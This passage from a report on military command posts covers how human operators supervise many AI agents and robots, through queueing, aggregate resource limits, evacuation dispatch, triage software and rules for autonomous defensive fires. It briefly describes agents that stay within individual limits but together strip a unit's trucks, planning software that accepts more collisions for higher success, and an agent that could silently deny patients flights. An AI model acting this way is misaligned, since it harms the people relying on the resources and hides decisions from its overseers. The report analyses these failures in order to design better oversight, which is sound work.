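In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the method's total penalty was at most 1.13 times the lowest possible. In larger fleets, it beat every simpler rule the researchers tried. The worst of these rules was to help stuck robots at random and ignore those about to get stuck. With nine robots and three operators, looking up the method's decision took less than two microseconds, while a rule that planned two steps ahead took about a minute.

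Dahiya and colleagues assumed that the probabilities of failure were known, that the operators were identical, and that the robots got into trouble independently of one another. The last assumption is false for fires agents watching the same raid, and the old probabilities become wrong when an enemy changes tactics.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, added learning, so that each correction by a human also trains the software that runs the whole fleet. At every time step, the method does the following:

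1. Give each robot a priority score and sort the robots by it.
2. Keep each human with the current robot until a minimum time has passed, and for longer if that robot still ranks high.
3. Send each free human to the highest-scoring robot that has no help. A robot with a score of zero gets none.
4. Add the humans' actions to the training data and update the robots.

The minimum time in step 2 prevents humans from switching back and forth between robots. The best version put stuck robots first, then those whose next action was uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it left stuck robots idle so that humans could spend their time teaching.

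Hoque and colleagues tested their method for dividing supervisors' time with 100 simulated robots and 10 software supervisors. The best version achieved up to 8.8 times as much success per unit of human effort as the alternatives. With four real robot arms and two humans, it did only slightly better than the alternatives. One reason was that a robot can be unsure which of several equally good moves to make, and then it doesn't need a human. The researchers also assumed that humans could switch between robots instantly and always understood what was happening. The 8.8-fold result is therefore weak evidence about how much a command post would gain.

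### Newer methods from 2026

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that, in a setting where agents can also search for missing information themselves, scoring each agent separately can't always identify which one the human should answer first. In its example, delay harms agent A more than agent B, but A has a 75% chance of finding its own answer, while B has a 10% chance. If these are the only two agents, the human should answer A first. If a third agent joins that can get its answer only from the human, the human should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the human free to help the third agent.

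The paper's Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the pairwise prices of attention to the lowest possible cost of each task alone. In each period it picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost, then recalculates when the situation changes.

In small simulated cases, this policy performed an average of 0.07% worse than the optimum. A version that ignored how tasks delay each other performed 1.24% worse, so simple scores are good enough when few agents share a human. The policy's advantage over that version grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

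The researchers also tested the policy with four agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had to choose suppliers. When searching was expensive, the policy saved 11.2% compared with the version that ignored sharing if the human was seldom available, but nothing if the human was always available. A post whose operators are usually free would gain little from such software.

*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) describes software that assigns each robot failure to the operator with the best expected result, taking urgency and current workload into account. The software estimates how well each operator handles each kind of failure and updates the estimate after every attempt. In simulations and user studies, this reduced robots' idle time and spread the work more widely than random assignment did. Random assignment is a weak comparison,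 because a real post would at least send surgical questions to someone with medical training.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained a robot to decide when to ask an operator for help by rewarding it for good results. In simulation and real-world user studies, the robot explored better while sending fewer alerts, and its operators had less work. The paper leaves the case of several robots competing for one operator to future work.

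### Shared operators, specialists and reserves

When any operator can answer any request, those who are free can take requests that would otherwise wait for a busy colleague. Suppose two command posts come under attack, and each has four operators who handle only fires requests. At the illustrative rates, 3.5% of requests arrive when all four are busy. If the posts shared their operators, six could do as well as the eight working separately. But sharing doesn't reduce the number of operators needed if one raid causes both posts' requests to arrive within the same few seconds.

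Shared operators also switch between kinds of work more often. In an illustrative case, the post under attack needs six shared operators or seven specialists at 70% utilisation, before requests are filtered. If switching takes shared operators more than about nine seconds per request, the post needs at least eight of them, and specialists are the better choice. A compromise is to give each operator a main specialty and train them to cover one other.

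The choice also depends on where the operators sit. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a study by the think tank CSIS of control over uncrewed combat aircraft, favours giving control to the mission leader when plans must change quickly, and to a command centre when many aircraft must concentrate on one objective. The study relies on fictional campaigns rather than trials, but the same division makes sense for agents. A central desk could handle routine supply requests for several units, while someone close to the fighting answers questions about a landing site under fire.

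Whoever answers requests, the command post needs spare operator time for surges, because waits climb steeply once operators are busy. Staff can keep operators in reserve without leaving them idle by giving them work they can drop at once, such as checking random samples of past decisions.

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, used the Erlang B formula to calculate how many remote supervisors self-driving cars would need when joining a motorway. They combined the requests from all the slip roads into one stream. A car needed a supervisor only if it and another vehicle could both reach the merging point within a few seconds. Cars needed supervisors far less often when they shared their planned paths and made room for each other. Hickert and colleagues conclude that preventing requests is more effective than adding supervisors. A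 command post can apply this by having supply agents share their routes, so that two convoys can settle which crosses a bridge first without asking a human.

### Batches and groups

Operators can save time by answering similar requests together. Suppose an operator needs 40 seconds to study the map and 20 seconds to decide each logistics request. Answering five requests separately takes 300 seconds, but answering them in one batch takes 140 because the operator studies the map only once. The drawback is the wait for the batch to fill. If ten requests arrive per hour, the last of the five arrives an average of 24 minutes after the first, and the average request waits 12 minutes. Batching is therefore best for requests that can wait or that arrive together, such as those that follow the loss of a bridge. The software should release a batch early if any request in it is close to its deadline.

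*When Should AI Agents Ask?* leaves to future work the case of a person who checks in and answers several questions in one session. It suggests that agents should have their questions ready when the session starts. This would suit a commander who has five minutes between meetings better than a queue designed for someone who is always at the desk.

An operator can also direct a group with one order, as the OFFSET commanders did with their robots. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for simulated teams of 200 aircraft in which a human would set goals and limits instead of steering each aircraft. A planning layer chooses a course of action, such as flanking left or spreading out. A faster layer turns that into movements, and a third carries them out and reports problems. Separate rules reject a plan if too few aircraft or radio links remain, and force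 a fallback if no permitted plan is left.

After a further stage of training, the share of simulated missions that succeeded rose from 56% to 70%, but the share with at least one collision inside a group rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. The software weighed keeping aircraft apart against other goals, so it could accept a higher risk of collision in return for other gains. Grosvenor and colleagues plan to make separation a hard limit that an independent check enforces.

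The tests do not show that one person can supervise 200 aircraft, because they did not measure any operator's workload and the software received its course of action instead of choosing one. An operator who saw only the rising success rate would have missed the extra collisions, so a group's supervisor needs hard limits on each member and a separate report whenever a member comes close to breaking one.

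## Handling logistics and casualty evacuation requests

Agents that each stay within their own limits can still do harm together. The danger is greatest in logistics, where agents make many small decisions without requesting approval. Report mode still suits most of these decisions, because someone can usually reverse a mistake before it does much harm, and operators can soon check enough decisions to know how often the agents are wrong.

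Report mode suits even more decisions when nobody is in the vehicle. A bad route along a road watched by enemy drones could kill a driver, but with a robot the only loss would be the machine and its load. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants robotic systems to do all frontline logistics, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 9,000 missions in March 2026. By August they had passed 25,000 a month, including supply, evacuation and combat missions, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

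### How twenty permitted diversions strip a unit

Suppose each logistics agent at the command post may borrow one truck from any unit for up to 12 hours and need only tell the logistics officer afterwards. (The figures are illustrative.) A fuel depot burns down, and 20 agents look for trucks to bring fuel from farther away. Each finds its nearest free truck in the same transport company, which has 20. Within a minute the agents have borrowed all of them, including the 14 that the company needed that night to carry ammunition to the guns.

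The logistics officer now has 20 reports, each describing an action within the agent's limit. The escalation rule did not help because each agent weighed the loss of one truck against an operator's time and found the loss too small to justify a request. That was correct for the first six trucks, which the company could spare. Taking each of the other 14 left a load of ammunition behind, but no agent had a count of the trucks already taken.

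The limit has to apply to the company's trucks, because tighter limits on each agent would not solve this. An agent can't take fewer than one truck, and a limit of zero would put every diversion in consent mode. Operators would then get 20 requests, which would take 20 minutes to answer at 60 seconds each.

### Limits on combined effect

The commander could decide that the company must keep 16 trucks, 14 for the ammunition and two in case of breakdowns. No more than four may then be away at once. The limit would work like this (figures illustrative):

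1. To borrow a truck, an agent makes a reservation in a shared ledger. A reservation is a time-limited claim that other agents must respect.
2. The ledger software counts the company's reservations and accepts or refuses the new one in a single step. If agents could check the count first and book later, all 20 might see four trucks free in the same second.
3. The software accepts the first four reservations, and the logistics officer gets four ordinary reports.
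4. The fifth attempt triggers a request to the person who holds the limit. The software adds the other 15 agents to the same request as they apply.
5. That person gives one answer for all 16, such as releasing two more trucks for the most urgent loads and sending the other agents to other companies.

The request should show who has the trucks, when they will return, what the company needs them for and what the waiting agents would carry. Even if answering it takes three minutes, that is 17 minutes less than answering 20 separate requests.

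The person who controls the limit on lending trucks should have authority over both the units that borrow them and the unit that lends them. An operator who deals with one fuel agent sees why it needs a truck but not what the company loses by lending it. At the command post, the logistics officer could release a fifth and a sixth truck, which would use up the margin for breakdowns. Only the commander could release a seventh, because that would leave ammunition behind.

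The same method can protect other things that many agents draw on.

| What could run out (all figures illustrative) | Limit on combined effect | Who may relax it |
|---|---|---|
| One company's trucks | No more than 4 away at once | Logistics officer up to 6, then the commander |
| Fuel at a depot | At least 30,000 litres left | Logistics officer |
| Surgical beds at a hospital | At least 2 free | Senior medical officer |
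| Evacuation helicopters | At least 1 ready to fly | Commander |

A simple count can miss important differences between trucks. If only two can carry fuel, both might be among the four that leave, so those two need their own limit. Agents might also book trucks just in case, so unused reservations should expire quickly. An agent that has lost its link can't consult the ledger, so the commander can issue a few permits in advance and count them against the limit. An agent without a link may then take a truck only if it holds a permit.

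A limit also protects only what somebody thought to list, so every hour or so the staff should add up the agents' reports by unit and look for any unit losing vehicles, fuel or spare parts to many agents at once.

### From injury report to launch

American forces distinguish medical evacuation, in which medical staff treat the patient on the way, from casualty evacuation, which uses any available vehicle and may include no care. In a reservation to NATO's evacuation doctrine, the United States calls medical evacuation a medical responsibility and casualty evacuation a command responsibility.

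When a soldier is wounded, the medic on the spot, or the senior soldier if there is no medic, classes the casualty as urgent, priority or routine. An urgent patient needs evacuation within one hour, a priority patient within four and a routine patient within 24, according to *Strategic Location and Dispatch Management of Assets in a Military Medical Evacuation*, a US Air Force dissertation (Jenkins, 2019). Urgent and priority injuries threaten life.

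The medic then radios a standard nine-line message. It includes the pick-up point, a radio frequency and call sign, the number of casualties in each category, any special equipment needed and the threat at the site. In US Army operations, the message goes to the aviation battalion that commands the helicopters. The battalion can send a helicopter, queue the call or pass the patient to casualty evacuation. It may queue a call even when a helicopter is free.

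Launch authority is the authority to order the flight. Under the same reservation to NATO's doctrine, the US Army keeps this authority over its own medical aircraft unless someone has agreed or ordered otherwise. A planning checklist in the *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) includes identifying who holds launch authority, so that a unit settles the question before anyone is hurt. The invented post's table of decision rights gives the commander the decision to land under fire, so the post's staff would need an agreement with the aviation battalion.

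An agent can do much of the work between the injury and the launch without making the main decisions.

| Step at the command post | What a human does | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Report the injury | The medic or senior soldier sends the message | Fill in the nine lines from the radio call and ask for missing ones |
| Set the category | The medic or senior soldier decides | Point out conflicts, such as a "routine" patient with a racing pulse |
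| Choose a hospital | An operator can veto the choice for a stable patient; a doctor decides for an unstable one | Check beds, surgeons and travel times |
| Choose the transport | The dispatcher decides | List the aircraft and vehicles with their arrival times |
| Judge the landing site | An aviation officer assesses the danger | Collect reports of weather and enemy fire |
| Launch | The holder of launch authority approves | Send the request, then alert the crew and the hospital |

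### The patient's need and the crew's risk

"Urgent" is a medical judgment about how soon a patient needs evacuation, not a decision about whether a crew should fly into enemy fire. Neither the medic, who cannot see the threats along the route, nor the aviation officer, who cannot assess the wound, has all the information needed for that decision.

Suppose an immediate flight would raise the patient's chance of survival from 60% to 85%, with a 3% risk of losing a crew of four (illustrative figures). On average, that saves 0.25 lives and loses 0.12, a net gain of 0.13. If the crew waits 20 minutes for an armed escort, the patient's chance falls to 80% and the risk to the crew falls to 1%, so the flight saves 0.20 lives and loses 0.04, a net gain of 0.16. The difference between the two net gains is smaller than the likely error in the estimates. The calculation also gives the crew's lives and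 the patient's equal weight, which the commander may or may not accept.

The agent should therefore show the commander the medical estimate and the crew's risk separately. If it combined them into one score, a medic who wrote "urgent" to be on the safe side could unknowingly push a crew into danger. Overcautious labels may be common. A simulation of evacuation in Azerbaijan assumed that 30% of the calls reported in the highest category were really less serious (Graves, Jenkins and Robbins, 2021, *Analyzing the Impact of Triage Classification Errors on Military Medical Evacuation Dispatching*).

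### Why the nearest helicopter should sometimes wait

According to Jenkins, the US military sends the nearest available helicopter to each call, whatever its category. Each flight makes sense on its own, but together they can leave no helicopter for the next urgent patient, much as the 20 diversions left no trucks for the ammunition. Al-Husseini (2025), in *Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making*, reports that balancing speed against coverage regularly challenges people on the Medical Evacuation Doctrine Course.

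Suppose a post has one helicopter left when a routine call comes in. As an illustration, say that sending it is worth 10 points, but if an urgent call arrives while it is away, that patient's wait subtracts 50 points. If the chance of such a call is *p*, sending the helicopter is worth 10 − 50*p* points on average. Holding it back is worth zero if the routine patient can safely go by road. The two choices are equal when *p* is 20%, and above that the helicopter should stay.

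If urgent calls arrive at random and the flight takes an hour, *p* reaches 20% when calls average about one every four and a half hours. The limit also depends on the alternative transport. If the routine patient would lose 5 points by going by road, holding the helicopter back is better only when *p* exceeds 30%.

Real dispatchers have several helicopters, and each choice changes what they can do next. Researchers describe this as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the outcome depends partly on chance and the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. In the evacuation models, the situation *s* covers where the helicopters are, which are busy and what call has just come in. The action *a* is to send a particular helicopter or to refuse the call, and some models also allow a queue. The value of a situation under the best choices is:

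V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, which is higher for more serious cases and faster responses. The sum is the average value of the situations s′ that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ (gamma), which Graves and colleagues set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

Graves and colleagues solved this exactly for four helicopters and an average of one call an hour. The best policy differed from the nearest-helicopter rule in 14% of situations, usually because it passed the patient to other transport. It held back the last free helicopter from a routine call, as in the small example, and in one case held back the last two. It performed only about 2% better than that rule. Errors in the categories reduced performance by 0.6% to 2.5%.

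Putting blood transfusion kits on one or two helicopters raised performance by 2.8% to 4.4%, more than the better dispatch policy did. Part of that gain comes from how the model measures time. For a helicopter with a kit, the measured time ends when it leaves the pick-up point with the patient, instead of at the hospital.

Larger dispatching problems involve too many possible situations to be solved exactly. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Military Medical Evacuation Dispatching Policies*, Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday (2021) trained a neural network to estimate the value of each situation. The resulting policies beat the nearest-helicopter rule in 27 of 30 simulated cases. In the main case, with a call every half hour on average, urgent patients reached hospital 39 minutes sooner. Jenkins' dissertation shows which patients fared worse.

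| Category | Passed to other transport: nearest helicopter | Passed to other transport: learned policy | Hours to hospital: nearest helicopter | Hours to hospital: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 34% | 7% | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| Priority | 35% | 77% | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Routine | 40% | 89% | 17.83 | 0.83 |

The hours cover only patients who went by helicopter. The policy improved the figures for priority patients partly by sending three-quarters of them by other transport, even though their injuries are also life-threatening. The model gave no reward for the patients sent by other transport and did not track what happened to them, so whether the policy saves lives overall depends on how good that transport is.

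The policy also sent more distant helicopters to some routine calls to keep nearer ones for urgent patients. It sometimes let a patient wait for a nearby helicopter that was about to become free instead of sending one from far away.

These gains depend on how busy the helicopters are. With a call every ten minutes, the model's total reward was up to 347% higher than under the nearest-helicopter rule. With a call every 50 minutes, the model did 12% to 26% worse than the rule in three of the six cases, which Jenkins attributes to poorly tuned settings. He thinks the nearest-helicopter rule is probably best in a quiet conflict. Robbins, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for the Aeromedical Evacuation Dispatching Problem*, reports gains of 9% to 12% with another method.

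Faster aircraft helped more than better dispatching. With the V-280 Valor, which flies almost twice as fast as the Black Hawk, the nearest-aircraft rule got urgent patients to hospital in 0.79 hours and passed on less than 5% of patients in every category.

Dispatchers can also redirect a helicopter that is on its way to a less serious case. In a separate simulation by Jenkins with a call every 40 minutes, a learned policy that allowed this cut the average time for urgent patients from 56 minutes to 48 and added one minute for priority patients. This is a better trade-off than in the main case because the added delay is so small.

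An agent at the command post could recommend holding a helicopter back, which would deny a patient a flight. If the agent sent requests only when it recommended a launch, nobody would notice the denial. The agent should therefore send the dispatcher a request whenever it would assign a patient to other transport, and name the transport it has found.

### Evacuation under drones in Ukraine

All these models rest on the assumption that helicopters can reach the wounded. Ukrainian surgeons report in *Management of thoracoabdominal gunshot injuries by using minimally invasive surgery* that they avoid medical flights because enemy missiles would very probably shoot the aircraft down. Their patients travel by ground instead, and when that is also too dangerous, the surgeons bring equipment forward to hospitals 20 to 40 km from the front.

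Evacuation now takes 24 to 72 hours, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. An American veteran quoted there said a friend's leg was amputated because of the delay, after a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat. *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex*, Censor.NET's summary of a New York Times story, describes soldiers who died in trenches while waiting. Russian drones attack both the wounded and the medics, and an anaesthetist called evacuation teams "big priority targets".

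Such delays make the standard time limits useless for ranking patients, because after a day's wait the urgent, priority and routine limits have all passed. Software that applies a default action to expired requests, as a deadline rule may when operators are overloaded, could drop every patient from the queue. A command post in these conditions needs a medic to reassess each patient regularly, and evacuation requests should never expire.

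Ground robots can reach some places that crews cannot. Defense News reports that one Ukrainian medical battalion completed six robotic evacuations in a day with two robots that together covered about 300 km. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes drone and artillery attacks on such robots.

Robot evacuations also need a lot of human attention. In one evacuation in the Kharkiv region, a robot carrying a wounded soldier got stuck in mud in an open field, and a second robot had to pull it out. The operation took more than six hours and occupied an operator, a navigator and a squad leader, according to UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*. Since two robots needed three people, the growing number of robot missions doesn't show that one person can supervise many evacuations.

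Treatment can sometimes reach a patient before transport does. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* that a soldier needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 km to safer ground. An evacuation agent should therefore be able to ask a doctor whether to send blood ahead, as well as choose a vehicle and a hospital.

### Matching triage software to a medic

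Triage means deciding which patients to treat or move first. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether software can make these decisions the way a particular human would. DARPA (2022) announced it as a way to build and test algorithms for difficult decisions with no agreed right answer. Ordinary AI tests need an answer key, which triage may lack because expert medics can disagree about the same patients.

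The programme's researchers therefore measure how a person decides and set the software to match. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a dataset that pairs each scenario with choices reflecting a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), an unadjusted model first treated a thief, who had the more serious injuries. Software set to weigh what patients deserve might treat someone else first.

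In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware, a contractor on the programme, explains how the system it built makes a choice. A language model scores each option on the chosen attributes and writes out its reasons. A simple formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target person's. Because the formula makes the final choice, a reviewer can see which score led to it.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested the approach with 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured how strongly each person tended to favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, favour their own unit, protect themselves, and search for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. Participants then saw decisions by software that matched them well, software that matched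 them badly, and an unadjusted version.

Participants chose the matched software over the unadjusted version 85% of the time. That equals the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). But participants had to pick one of the two, so the result does not show that they would rather delegate than decide for themselves. Matching was only weakly correlated with trust (about 0.22) and accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in it.

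In similar trials with British medics in October 2025, researchers did not at first tell the medics that the decisions came from AI, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*. Early findings suggest that a closer match could make medics more willing to delegate.

None of these results shows that more patients would survive. A medic who favours comrades may well trust software that does the same, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A command post could reasonably match software to a doctor's views on searching for more casualties, but it should not let the software copy a doctor's preference for their own unit or for patients who seem more deserving.

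### The dispute over automated triage

*American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes several objections to automated triage. An algorithm may rely on biased data or fail in situations its data do not cover. It is also unclear who is to blame when its decision leads to a death. Families often want to know that the person responsible did their best or feels regret, and software cannot give them either assurance.

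A command post can address the question of blame by naming a senior medical officer who approves the ranking rules and is accountable for the results. But that officer may never have heard of the patient who died, so the family's objection remains. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes another approach, for a drone that would give medics information for triage. From the design stage onwards, the developers consider the effects on medics, casualties, commanders and civilians, and especially how much control the medics keep.

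Supporters of automation reply that delay also kills. Jenkins warns that any delay in a dispatch decision may significantly reduce a casualty's chance of survival, and long waits in Ukraine have harmed the wounded. Human triage is also imperfect, as the assumed 30% rate of overstated calls suggests.

The evidence from Ukraine supports this reply less than it seems to. Patients there wait mainly because drones attack anyone who comes for them, and deciding faster who goes first would not change that. At the command post in a quiet hour, an evacuation request waits about one minute and takes two more to answer (illustrative figures). Removing the human would therefore save about three minutes on a journey that may take an hour, which is too little to justify giving up a doctor's judgment.

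The case for automation is much stronger when casualties arrive faster than people can assess them. In the earlier illustrative overload, the evacuation backlog grew by two requests an hour, so 12 patients would be waiting for a decision after six hours. The post could then let software rank patients in veto mode, on medical grounds alone. The ranking would take effect if no doctor responded within five minutes (illustrative). The software could raise a patient's category but never lower it, and only a human could refuse a patient transport. However, every patient the software wrongly moves up makes someone else wait longer.

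## Supervising defensive fires when seconds count

A patient in stable condition can wait three minutes for an operator's answer, but an incoming missile may land before then. For defensive fires, the staff have to start from the time available and work out what a human can do in it:

time to decide = (distance at detection / speed) − time to identify and intercept

| Incoming object (all figures illustrative) | Speed | Detected at | Arrives in | Time to identify and intercept | Time to decide |
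|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 s | 40 s | 60 s |
| Missile | 250 m/s | 10 km | 40 s | 35 s | 5 s |

At the command post in a quiet hour, a fires request with top priority waits an average of 31 seconds and takes another 20 to answer (illustrative). The total of 51 seconds is within the 60 seconds the drone allows, but about a third of requests would wait more than 40 seconds and be answered too late. Most of these arrive while the operator is early in a two-minute answer about a casualty. If fires requests can interrupt other work, the wait almost disappears, and an operator has time to approve each shot at a drone.

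No change to the queue helps with the missile, because even an operator who is free and already watching the screen needs 20 seconds and has five. Veto mode fails for the same reason. Earlier detection gives less extra time against a fast object, since each additional kilometre of detection range adds 20 seconds for the drone but only four for the missile.

### Why approving each shot fails in a raid

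In an illustrative attack, the post's 40 fires agents send 240 requests an hour, and each takes 20 seconds to answer. One operator can answer at most 180 requests an hour, so at least 60 go unanswered, whatever the priority rule.

Answering requests in order of arrival makes the result much worse. Four requests come in each minute, and the operator can answer only three. If they arrive evenly, after about two minutes a new request has two ahead of it. It waits 40 seconds and takes another 20 to answer, just as the drone's 60 seconds run out. After that, the operator will approve almost every shot too late. Software that drops expired requests could keep the share answered in time near three-quarters, but no rule can raise it further.

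Extra operators help against drones unless too many arrive at once. Five operators reserved for fires would usually be enough at this rate, but each can answer only three requests in 60 seconds. In an illustrative case where 20 drones appear at once, the operators run out of time before they reach the last five. Extra operators do not help against the missile. Cutting each answer to five seconds would help, but an operator can do little more in that time than accept the agent's label.

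Better control software does not remove this limit if a human still approves every attack. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, Richard Drake proposes that one person supervise many drones, with software handling navigation and coordination while the operator sets objectives and authorises engagements. But in a raid, authorising engagements is the task that overloads the operator.

### Making the decision before the raid

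The alternative is for a human to decide earlier, and about more than one shot at a time. Air-defence units already have an order for this, the weapons control status. It sets the conditions under which weapons may fire in a particular area for a particular time. In its manual on air and missile defence, the U.S. Army (2020) lists three:

- **Weapons hold:** units fire only in self-defence or when a higher authority orders it.
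- **Weapons tight:** units fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons free:** units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

A unit that cannot identify an object must not shoot at it under weapons tight, but may under weapons free. A commander who moves from tight to free therefore authorizes units to shoot at any unidentified object in the area, possibly hours before one appears.

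Weapons hold needs extra care with agents because Army doctrine allows firing in self-defence under every weapons control status. A human crew has some sense of what an attack on it looks like, but an agent might treat anything that flies towards its gun as an attack, and weapons hold would then prevent very little firing. The commander has to define the self-defence exception for agents or deny it to them.

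The post's commander may also lack the authority to choose the status. The air-defence units are under Army command, but an area air defence commander, usually from the air force component, controls their fire because it takes place in shared airspace. The post's commander would need to be delegated that authority. The Army does delegate it when a battle intensifies, sometimes down to the leader of a single missile team.

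A status alone is too broad for software, so the order should add a zone, a class of target, an expiry time and a limit on how many targets the agents may engage before a human decides again. The post's order for one night might look like this.

| Target class (all figures illustrative) | Status | Zone | Expires | Targets before a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shells, rockets and missiles on course to hit the post | Tight | Within 10 km | At 06:00 | 40 |
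| Drones heading for the post without a friendly identification code | Tight | Within 5 km | After 2 hours | 10 |
| Any aircraft that could carry people | Hold, with no self-defence exception for agents | Everywhere | When the commander changes it | None; a human approves each shot |

As an illustration, suppose the order covers the objects in 200 of the 240 requests an hour, and half of those objects are drones. The operator spends 800 seconds answering the other 40 requests. The limits require 12 or 13 renewals an hour, which take about 750 seconds if the operator spends a minute on each. The total is about 1,550 seconds, or 43% of one operator's time instead of 133%.

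The agents should ask for a renewal before they reach the limit. For example, if drones arrive every 15 seconds, a request sent after the sixth of ten permitted engagements gives the operator a minute to answer. An enemy can still use up the limit by sending cheap drones, and the agents must then hold fire. The commander should choose the limit personally, because a low one endangers the people at the post and a high one endangers friendly aircraft.

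Early warning gives the commander time to change the order. According to the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), units generally broadcast the warning "LOOKOUT" when an air threat comes within 30 km of a division's or brigade's area. The drone in the example would take ten minutes to cover that distance, and the missile would take two. Two minutes is far too little time to approve each shot against a raid, but it may be enough to approve or refuse a prepared order.

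### What a stop command stops

The operator also needs a way to stop firing that the order allows. Army doctrine has several commands for this, which differ in how they treat missiles already in the air. "Hold fire", the emergency command, requires crews to stop firing and, if technically possible, to prevent missiles in flight from hitting. "Cease fire" ends the firing sequence against one target but lets missiles in flight continue.

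A narrower command, "engage hold", prevents a Patriot or THAAD missile-defence system in automatic mode from attacking one specified target. Crews mainly use it to avoid a second launch at a target they are already engaging. The post could use a similar command to protect a friendly helicopter without switching off the rest of its defences.

Stopping the agents takes time. In an illustrative case, an operator needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and five to send the stop command. Agents that engage a new target every five seconds would engage three more in that time. Those three engagements are part of the risk the commander accepts by signing the order.

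If the link fails, the command never arrives. Under Army doctrine, the commander of a cut-off unit with a human crew takes full responsibility and follows the latest rules and status. A gun with no crew has nobody to take over, so the expiry time is the only limit on duration that still works. That is a reason to authorize the gun to fire at drones for two hours but at shells for the whole night, because friendly drones may start using the airspace, while friendly shells should not be landing on the post.

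### How existing air defences divide the work

The Army's three modes of control for air defence resemble the modes in this report's terminology, but one name is misleading.

| Army mode | How the unit gets permission to fire | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | A higher headquarters authorises each engagement | Consent mode |
| Decentralised | The unit engages under its rules while headquarters watches and steps in by exception | Veto mode |
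| Autonomous | The unit has lost all communications and its commander decides | A human decision made locally |

"Autonomous" in the last row describes a crew without a radio link, whether or not the weapon is automatic. U.S. Army doctrine uses centralised control to reduce the chance of shooting at friendly aircraft, and decentralised control to increase the chance of engaging an enemy as soon as it comes within range.

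Patriot has an automatic mode, but its crews typically engage aircraft on an order from the engagement authority, sent by voice or data link. The Army places a three-person fire-control team beside whoever holds that authority, day and night, to keep the authority close to the information. Commanders can also set a different level of approval for ballistic missiles than for aircraft. This makes sense because a ballistic missile has a recognisable path, while friends and enemies may fly the same type of aircraft. Even with these controls, Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft.

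Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships, also lets its crew either make each firing decision or activate prewritten rules under which the system engages matching threats automatically.

Short-range weapons leave a distant headquarters less time to decide. According to the Army's manual, the response to rockets and small drones cannot wait for authorisation through the full chain of command, so the lowest level decides. For Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles, that level is a human crew. The crew works within a sector and a status set by higher command, and must identify every aircraft by sight before firing.

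The land-based Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds, can find and engage targets by itself. It intercepts only rounds that it predicts will land inside a protected area. People therefore make part of the decision before the attack, when they set the boundaries of that area.

Just Security reports that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but armed forces use them semi-autonomously only because doctrine and policy require it. A new order could therefore remove the human from the decision without any change to the software, so anyone evaluating such a system should find out who can change its mode and how quickly.

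### The local-defence provision

Directive 3000.09 makes special provision for defence against fast attacks. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts a weapon from that review if its intended use meets all of these terms:

- An operator supervises the weapon and can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions.
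- The weapon attacks materiel, meaning equipment.
- Its purpose is local defence against attacks that leave little time or arrive in overwhelming numbers.
- It defends an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

The weapon does not have to be at the base it protects, because the exemption includes networked defence. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and robotic vehicles against materiel targets, even if the attack is neither fast nor large.

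Both additions date from 2023. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered only manned installations and weapons aboard manned platforms, and expressly ruled out humans as targets. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the changes make it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the update, called it "clarifications and refinements" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

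An exempt weapon still needs ordinary approval, a legal review and realistic tests. It must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Officials must document why the exemption applies, and commanders may not use the weapon outside the exemption's terms without specific approval. If a weapon does require senior review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for an urgent military need. Congress must now receive notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

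The post's order for drones would make its guns autonomous weapons under the directive, even though a commander signed the order. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class. "Drones heading for the post without a friendly code" is a general class, so the post would have to rely on the local-defence exemption or go through senior review.

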